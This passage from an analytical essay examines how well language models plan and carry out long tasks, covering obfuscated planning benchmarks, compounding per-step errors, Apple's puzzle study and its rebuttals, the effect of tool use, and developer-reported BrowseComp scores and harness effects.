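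Rovers and Sokoban don't have such a recipe. Rovers involves up to 29 vehicles with different jobs. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. The newer models in the revision still trail the planners badly in both.

A single domain is weak evidence of a trend, however. On obfuscated Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 45 tasks and its successor solved only 31. That drop is just beyond the margin of error, but it is the worst of eight domain results, and one such drop could easily occur by chance among eight comparisons. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld tasks with random names and only 21 with the ordinary ones, even though renaming cannot make a problem logically easier. The model generally wrote much more reasoning on obfuscated tasks, which may have helped, but the difference could also be due to chance.

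### Recognising a domain under random names

A model trained on many texts about planning might still recognise an obfuscated domain from the structure of its rules. If four actions pick things up, put them down, stack them and unstack them, the domain is Blocksworld whatever the actions are called. The model could then use a textbook method it learned in training.

Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition in four of the eight domains. They reply that a remembered method for a known puzzle cannot explain success in the other four. The totals give this reply some support. The four recognised domains contain 180 tasks, so at least 51 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 solutions must have come from the other domains.

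Recognition also doesn't explain the trend well. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on much of the same literature, yet it solved no obfuscated tasks. Knowing that a puzzle is Sokoban also doesn't supply the moves. But recognition does weaken the claim that success on obfuscated tasks reflects reasoning from the rules alone.

The loss caused by obfuscation has itself shrunk. It cost GPT-5 about a quarter of its solved tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6%.

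### Cost and plan length

In the first version, running GPT-5 on 720 problems cost about $100, or $14 per 100 problems. The PlanBench group paid $42 per 100 for o1-preview on much smaller problems, so the price of a solved problem has fallen steeply. DeepSeek's R1 cost $9 in total and solved 157 standard and 93 obfuscated tasks.

Classical planners still need far fewer computing resources. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while LAMA was allowed 8 GiB of ordinary memory. They conclude that language models are orders of magnitude less efficient and say they are not suggesting that these models replace planners. Language models can accept tasks in plain English, but that advantage doesn't apply here because every task had already been written in PDDL.

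The study also counts any valid plan as a success, however long. The same rule applied to LAMA, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about which system finds shorter plans. Long plans are harder to get right because errors build up, yet the models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

### Low scores on older models

Critics can cite low scores on several recent benchmarks as evidence against all this. The models' release dates matter a great deal when interpreting these scores, because a benchmark paper often appears a year or more after the models tested in it.

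*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) breaks planning into eight smaller skills. In one task, a model must list every action possible in a given state, and in another it must find the first impossible step in a plan. Programs check the answers. With a few exceptions, all models scored below 65%, and the paper concludes that they lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible.

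The models are old, though. According to Papernotes' *ACPBench Hard*, a secondary summary of the paper, they include GPT-4o, o1-preview, R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the same summary, R1 scores 5% on listing the possible actions. Yet R1 solved 157 of the 360 competition tasks, where every action in a plan had to be possible when its turn came. R1 probably scored so low on the listing question because it requires a complete list, so leaving out one action fails it. Choosing one legal action is a different and easier skill. o1-preview's 26% on finding the first faulty step is also misleading, since 86% of its errors were off by exactly one position.

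These scores may well reflect a real weakness in models from that period, but they can't establish whether newer models share it. Testing newer models would be easy, because the data are public and a widely used testing program includes the validators for *ACPBench Hard*.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) covers 4,209 cases in 22 areas. In its main task, which has 1,109 cases, a model reads a request and a list of tools and writes a whole plan before acting. GPT-5 produced a correct plan in 74.5% of cases, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o, from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 71.3%, compared with 55.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both gains are far larger than the sampling error. The newest of the 12 models tested is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

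Another language model graded these plans by comparing them with reference solutions, so the scores are less reliable than those from VAL. On a smaller sample, adding irrelevant tools to the list cut GPT-5's rate of correct plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, a weakness that a headline score would miss.

### Travel plans and shopping carts

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test something closer to everyday planning in *DeepPlanning*. They work for Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen's own models appear in the ranking. In 120 travel tasks, each written in both Chinese and English, an agent must produce a trip schedule that is accurate to the minute and includes costs. For each task, it can query a database of about 7,700 records on flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The agent discovers some constraints only by looking them up, such as a museum being closed on the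 planned day. In another 120 tasks, it must fill a shopping cart at the lowest price while following rules about combining coupons. The researchers adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best solution.

A program scores the results, after a language model converts the travel schedule into a fixed format. A travel plan counts as fully correct only if it passes the program's checks on eight aspects of common sense, such as opening hours and correct sums, and meets all of the user's requests. Each model ran every task four times with up to 400 tool calls.

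In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, averaged 44.6% over the two kinds of task. It got only 35.0% of travel plans fully right. Those figures look like a wall, but by March Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, led with 58.9%. Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page gives these results for three models from August 2025, December 2025 and February 2026:

| Model | Travel: common sense | Travel: user's requests | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: fully correct |
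|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 78.7 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

The share of fully correct travel plans more than tripled in about six months. The rise from 35.0% to 61.5% is over four standard errors, even if the two languages and the repeated runs add no independent information. Shopping scores did not rise from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 scored five points higher, which is within the margin of error for 120 tasks.

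In the travel columns, whether models appear to have improved also depends on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on both partial measures, but its rate of flawless plans was nearly twice as high, apparently because its errors were concentrated in fewer plans.

Between January and March, Qwen also changed some shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers. These changes raised GPT-5.2's average from 44.6% to 48.2%, while its travel scores stayed the same. The right baseline for the new leader's 58.9% is therefore 48.2%, which makes the gain 11 points instead of 14.

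The settings made an even larger difference. In January, GPT-5.2 scored 44.6% with high reasoning effort and 4.5% with none. When a benchmark paper doesn't report the effort setting, readers can mistake a low setting for a weak model. An unreported low setting may explain why GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2% of PlanBench's Mystery problems in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), far fewer than o1-preview had solved in 2024. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% in the same comparison.

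### Acting step by step, and tasks with no solution

A model that writes better plans does not always take better actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared planning with acting on 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. In the offline version, a model read the task in English and returned a whole plan. In the online version, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

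The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online. Acting online should be at least as easy, because the limit on calls left an agent room to look up the task, work out the whole plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. The shortfall must therefore come from what the agents did, which was mostly to act without checking the state. Giving them a memory of past mistakes or a second model as a critic didn't help. The four models come from only two families, and one is the small and old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the exact figures don't represent frontier models.

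The same agents recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of attempts. o1-preview had recognised 27% of PlanBench's impossible problems, and newer models have not clearly improved on every version of this skill. Sun and colleagues tested this skill with 100 cases for each of four reasons a request might be impossible. When necessary information was missing, GPT-4o declined in 39% of cases and GPT-5 in 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 65% and Gemini 3 Pro in 43%, a drop of about three standard errors. When a necessary tool was missing, GPT-4o declined in 30% of cases and GPT-5 in 75%.

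The results on requests with missing information are closer to a real plateau than any of the scores on solvable tasks. Models still have plenty of room to improve, and two successive Gemini models got worse. However, the results only cover models up to November 2025, and whether a model refuses may depend as much on how its developer trains it to treat users as on its ability to plan.

### Models released since the spring of 2026

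The newest model in the competition study is Gemini 3.1 Pro, so evidence on later models must come from other tests. Several of these tests include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

*MobilePA-Bench* (2026) evaluates how well assistants on mobile phones plan, including how they use tools and memory and delegate work to other agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.87%, Claude Opus 5 75.71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.16%. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.05%, almost ten points less than Opus 5.

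The change is larger on *MindTopo* (2026), which uses puzzles about topology, the study of how shapes connect regardless of their size. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.80% on the tasks that require planning, up from 8.00% for GPT-5.5, an earlier model in the same series. Every model did worse on planning than on questions that only require reasoning about the shapes, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.54%.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) uses robot tasks to test models that accept images as well as text. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon took the first two places in planning. Of the 157 planning tasks, only 8 were solved by all ten models, and 39 were solved by just one or two. Part of that spread may come from the harness, since some tasks allowed 101 rounds of action and others only eight. The results show how much room for improvement remains, but measuring the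 rate of improvement would require running older models under the same conditions.

Papers from 2026 still report very low planning scores, but usually for weaker models or under tight limits. In *EvoPlan* (2026), open models run locally solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems directly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as they replaced more of the names. But they capped the output at 2,048 tokens, and QwQ-32B had typically needed 15,000 or more to solve a renamed puzzle. Their introduction, from October 2026, cites an earlier finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks, but by then Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 68% of the standard competition tasks.

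## Why small gains per step matter over long tasks

In the planning tests, a single illegal move was enough to invalidate a plan of several hundred steps. Success on long problems therefore depends heavily on a model's error rate per step. A drop in that rate too small to notice on a short test can still determine whether the model finishes a long task.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and cannot repair a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for the length gives

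H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is the length of task that the model completes at that rate. The middle column of the table uses s = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting each step right, independent of the other steps. When p is close to 1, the model can complete a task of about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps half the time, so halving the error rate per step doubles the length of that task.

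Suppose an older model is 99% accurate per step and a newer one is 99.9% accurate. On a test of 500 one-step questions, the expected gain is 0.9 points and the standard error of the difference is 0.47, so the gain is just inside the margin of error. The newer model would look no better on this test, although it can complete tasks ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the length of task a model can complete can grow exponentially even as gains on short tests shrink. To keep doubling the length, accuracy per step has to rise from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. Each gain is half the previous one, so a chart of one-step accuracy flattens while the length keeps doubling. But the formula doesn't guarantee that developers can keep halving the error rate. If the error rate stuck at 0.1%, the length would stay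 at 693 steps. Pessimists have used the same arithmetic. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions and called language models of this kind "doomed" on one of his slides.

### Repairs, hard steps and mixed tasks

A model that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than pⁿ. The harness can also help fix mistakes, as a checking program did for o1-preview on the larger Blocksworld problems. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves, without making an error. It divided the work among many agents, sampled several answers for each step and took a vote.

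Voting works well here because it lowers the error rate per step. If three independent answers are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two of them are wrong only 0.03% of the time, so the longest task a model can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting helps much less when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model can improve on most of them while its success rate on the whole task rises only a little. If it completes 99 steps with 99.9% accuracy each and one step with 50% accuracy, it finishes the task about 45% of the time. Perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise that only to 50%.

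Whole tasks differ too, so it is hard to tell from average scores how failures build up. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, since ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) is 0.32. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a fraction between a quarter and a sixth. By February 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

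Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish that risk declines during a task. Suppose accuracy per step is 99.9% in half of all tasks and 95% in the rest. The average success rate is then 51% at 50 steps and 46% at 100, whereas a single constant rate that gave 51% at 50 steps would give 26% at 100. The risk seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Comparing repeated runs of the same tasks is more informative. From such runs, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell, and signs that it rose for several frontier models. That result relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and it could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

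### Execution with the plan supplied

To study long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one whose difficulty comes almost entirely from its length. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to execute the steps.

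The first experiment used one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. Among open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. The larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones, though a one-step test would have shown almost no difference between most of them. This is some evidence against the pretraining claim, but only for models far smaller than frontier models.

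The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers, but they had most of their trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

In another experiment, the group measured how many words a model could process in a single reply and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the accuracy per step for each length, calculated from the formula with s = 0.8.

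| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, answering directly | fewer than 4 | below 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 100 | about 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

These per-step accuracies are inferred from task length and may not match the models' actual error rates, because a reasoning model can check its work or add numbers in groups. Still, they show how much a one-step test could miss. GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but detecting the difference between their inferred accuracies, 99.99% and 99.81%, would take about 2,400 one-step questions with a flawless answer key. The task lengths are also rough, since the frontier models had only 20 to 50 runs each.

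Since V3 and R1 share a base model, the gap between them comes from R1's reasoning. Writing out the steps also helped ordinary models considerably. Because a neural network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once, the group also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to compute in one step. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, while reasoning models managed much longer chains.

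### When a model sees its own mistakes

The short runs of the open models suggested that accuracy was falling as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with answers that were all correct or included a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted that turn as correct if the model correctly updated its last reported total, so an earlier error did not automatically count again.

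Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. Their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, and greater size did not prevent this. The group calls this effect self-conditioning and suggests that it occurs because a model trained to produce a likely continuation will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

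Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less prone to continue a pattern, or because the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns helped ordinary models too, but asking models to recheck their totals did not reliably solve the problem.

Something similar probably happens outside the experiment. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and estimated that repeated or compounding mistakes of this kind were involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates depend on the readers' judgement. The group also cautions that better execution on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real agents have to choose their own steps.

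### Apple's four puzzles

Three months earlier, Apple researchers had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from long tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
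| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one free space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks | roughly proportional to N |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

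On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18.2% of attempts and failed almost completely with nine. Reasoning models wrote more reasoning text as the puzzles grew, until about the size at which they began to fail, and then wrote less, although they usually had plenty of budget left. This drop was clearest in o3-mini. Giving the models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. The researchers concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

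Compounding errors can explain part of this. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the probability of success. With a constant accuracy of 99.5% per move, a model would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 53% with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size. Progress is also hard to see on such a chart, because a model that can reliably make ten times as many moves would collapse only three or four disks later.

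The algorithm result also fits this reading. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already had the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed in carrying it out. If so, supplying the plan again would make little difference.

But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle, but with 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. In River Crossing it typically failed around the fourth of 11 moves. That puzzle is tiny, with at most 128 possible arrangements of three pairs and a boat by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those break the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw few examples of larger versions of River Crossing in training because they are rare on the web.

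### Output limits and an impossible crossing

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He first objects that models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models had already collapsed before nine disks. He responds that models choose to cut long answers short, and cites a rerun in which one wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some of the drop in reasoning text, but it cannot explain the illegal moves that the simulator typically found about 100 moves into the 1,023-move solution to the ten-disk puzzle.

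The objection to River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, yet the original experiment counted every answer to it as a failure. The revision drops these cases because larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle. The main result still holds, because models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the puzzle can be solved with three pairs.

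Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models could state the method, but the program is a standard exercise that they had probably seen in training. Their success doesn't show that they could carry out 32,767 moves without running a program.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of words causes the errors. With the randomness turned off, R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but errors could still compound, since a model without randomness can still get a small share of its steps wrong.

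### Reruns and newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each request starting from the position already reached. Each reply could then be short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In the baseline runs of *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 also reached their limit at roughly seven or eight disks in a single reply.

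On solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which needs up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves are legal. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, and the compounding formula works only where the steps are about equally hard.

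Apple's result holds up as a description of reasoning models from early 2025. Without tools, they failed at long, exact procedures well before reaching their output limits, and they also failed at some short puzzles with strict constraints. The result is weak evidence for a fundamental barrier, and it is no evidence for a plateau because the study compares puzzle sizes rather than successive generations of models. Later models have produced valid plans of more than 500 steps on newly generated planning problems.

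But the weakness persists in 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on hidden logical formulas with many terms. The prompt reveals the first terms and 32 rows of data, and the model has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that contribution, so the calculation grows with the number of known terms.

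| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code at the largest size were server errors. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate falls about as much as it would if errors compounded. A problem with 127 known terms takes about 8.5 times as much calculation as one with 15, so a 60% success rate with 15 terms would fall to about 1% (0.6 to the power 8.5). The observed rate was 3%. The 60% is only a loose estimate, though, because it comes from ten attempts.

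In another experiment, with two smaller Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the conversation but no longer let the models run code. Accuracy on the next step dropped to chance, and three chances to revise the answer did not help, so the benefit had come from running the program.

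## BrowseComp scores reported by developers

Tools made a great difference in the experiment with hidden formulas, and BrowseComp takes them for granted: every model gets a search engine and a way to open web pages. The test, by Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 1,266 questions, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results.)

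### Hard to find, easy to check

A typical question gives several clues about a person, work or event and asks for a name or another short answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later test of the same kind that uses recent facts, shows what "hard to find" can mean. It excluded any question whose answer appeared in the first three pages of search results for that question. Three people who had not written the question then tried to solve it, and the question was discarded if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

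Those rules are for the later test, but its writers learned the intended difficulty from BrowseComp. Each writer had to attempt ten BrowseComp questions, spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and answer at least two correctly. This low pass mark suggests that the makers expected even people hired for this work to fail most BrowseComp questions.

Here is an invented question with the same structure. A lighthouse keeper's daughter published a single cookbook between 1920 and 1935. Her brother played goalkeeper for a national football team, and the school where she later taught is now a museum. What is the cookbook's title?

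None of the clues includes a name, so searching for the whole question finds nothing. An agent could start with cookbooks or museums in old schools, but there are thousands of each. Goalkeepers are a better start because lists of national players exist. Suppose 400 men fit the period. Most of their biographies won't mention a father's job or a sister, so the agent would also have to look through local newspapers and family histories. Reading just one 5,000-token page for each man would use two million tokens. A cleverer agent might combine two clues, search for lighthouse families with a footballing son, and find the right one within twenty pages. Checking a candidate against the clues takes only about four pages. Writing such a question is far easier than answering it, because the writer can start from the answer and collect clues about it.

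An agent can recover from a mistake in BrowseComp, whereas an illegal move in PlanBench makes the whole plan fail. If it researches the wrong goalkeeper, it wastes some tokens and can then try the next one. The compounding formula therefore doesn't apply directly, and the token budget matters much more.

An agent can also skip most of the search by guessing the answer from memory and then checking it. When *LiveBrowseComp* took away all tools, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools, and search added 49.4 points. A BrowseComp score therefore combines knowledge and search, so better pretraining could raise a model's score without making it better at browsing.

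A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. For example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade Claude Opus 5. Comparing two short answers is easier than grading a whole plan, but it works only if the reference answer is right.

### The scores from December 2025 to September 2026

Developers run BrowseComp themselves and publish the results when they release a model. The main sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its system cards for earlier models, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table fills gaps with developers' results reproduced by R&D World (2026) and All Things How or collected on Steel.dev's leaderboard. Scores are percentages, and dates are of release or first report.

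| Date | Model | One agent | Several agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9 | – | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | – | Anthropic, quoting Google |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | – | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 87.9 | – | R&D World |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.3 | – | All Things How |
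| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | – | Anthropic, quoting OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 | – | Steel.dev |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | R&D World |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 | OpenAI; Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2 | – | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 93.6 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | – | OpenAI |

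In October 2026, no single-agent score on Steel.dev's leaderboard was higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Some entries are a little uncertain. For instance, the leaderboard lists Claude Mythos Preview at 86.9%, a point lower than R&D World does.

Public leaderboards also list three OpenAI systems from 2025: Deep Research at 51.5%, ChatGPT agent at 68.9% and GPT-5 at 54.9%. ChatGPT agent came out shortly before GPT-5 and scored 14 points higher, but it was a product built for browsing and other computer work. GPT-5's lower score therefore does not mean that OpenAI's models had become worse.

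In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, although both had a budget of ten million tokens. The drop is about 56 questions, or nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, where the share of software repairs solved rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. But on one test of retrieving details from very long texts, the score fell from 78.3% to 32.2%. This may explain the drop on BrowseComp, since a browsing agent has to find small details in a lot of text.

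The harness may have contributed too. On DeepSearchQA, another test of web research, Opus 4.7 first scored 89.1%, below Opus 4.6's 91.3%. When Anthropic reran both with a budget of one million tokens and no summaries of earlier work, Opus 4.7 scored higher, with 89.4% to Opus 4.6's 88.7%. On BrowseComp, a rerun with a changed harness raised Opus 4.7's score only from 79.3% to 79.8%.

The setback was short. Opus 4.8 reached 84.3% six weeks later, about level with Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 reached 90.8% in July. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's Opus models from February to May would have seen no progress on BrowseComp, but Opus 5 then gained 6.5 points.

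### Token budgets and memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For Anthropic's recent models, the limit is about a million tokens. To let an agent work for longer, the harness uses context compaction, which replaces the full record of the work so far with a summary. In Anthropic's BrowseComp runs, this happens whenever the record reaches 200,000 tokens. With a budget of ten million tokens, an agent could work through roughly fifty stretches of that length, if the budget counts each token once. That is enough to read about 2,000 pages of the length assumed in the lighthouse example.

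The summaries produced by compaction leave things out. OpenAI gives the example of a programming session in which the summary omits why an attempted fix failed. A browsing agent whose summary had a similar gap might investigate a goalkeeper it had already ruled out. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

The choice of memory method can change a score by more than a new model does. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% when the harness discarded the old record and 69.0% when it used a simple method of condensing it, a gap of 9.6 points, or over five standard errors. Other models are less sensitive. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% with a full million-token window and no compaction, a difference within the margin of error.

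The effect of the budget is easier to see as a curve. Let B be the number of tokens allowed per question. The score is then

S(B) = (questions answered correctly within B tokens) / 1,266

If an agent works in the same way whatever its budget, S(B) cannot fall as B grows. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the agent would have solved more questions with more tokens. If it has levelled off, the remaining failures have another cause, such as poor search strategy or faulty questions. A fair comparison between two models uses the same B for both or, better, their whole curves.

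Anthropic published a curve of BrowseComp accuracy against the number of tokens allowed for Claude Opus 4.8, and reports that accuracy generally rises with the token limit. According to Steel.dev, the curve for Claude Opus 5 runs from one million to ten million tokens and ends at 90.2%. The official score of 90.8% comes from a run with a different effort setting.

A model can also improve by needing fewer tokens for the same result. Steel.dev's entry for Claude Mythos Preview lists a higher score than Opus 4.6's with 4.9 times fewer tokens. If users pay per token, that is a large improvement, but the BrowseComp score rose by only a few points because it doesn't measure token use.

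OpenAI doesn't give a token budget for its scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Each is the highest score at any effort setting, from runs in its research environment or through its API. Taking the highest of several runs tends to raise a score slightly because it favors lucky runs. This matters little when comparing two OpenAI models tested in the same way, but it makes comparisons between companies less certain.

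Scores listed side by side in a developer's table may not come from a common test. Anthropic states that it took competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications, and OpenAI's table has the same scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 as Anthropic's. This agreement probably shows only that one company copied the other's numbers correctly, although Steel.dev calls it cross-validation.

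A model's score can differ widely between its developer's harness and a shared one. DeepSeek reported 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its most thorough reasoning mode, with one attempt per question. In the shared harness of *LiveBrowseComp*, the same model scored 69.8%, even though a question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. The reasoning settings may also have differed, so the harness may not explain the whole gap of nearly 14 points.

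### One agent or several

The highest scores in the table come from several copies of a model working together. For Claude Opus 4.8, one agent scored 84.3% and the best group scored 88.5%. For Claude Mythos 5, the scores were 88.0% and 93.3%. Adding agents raised Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points, much more than the 0.1-point difference between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June.

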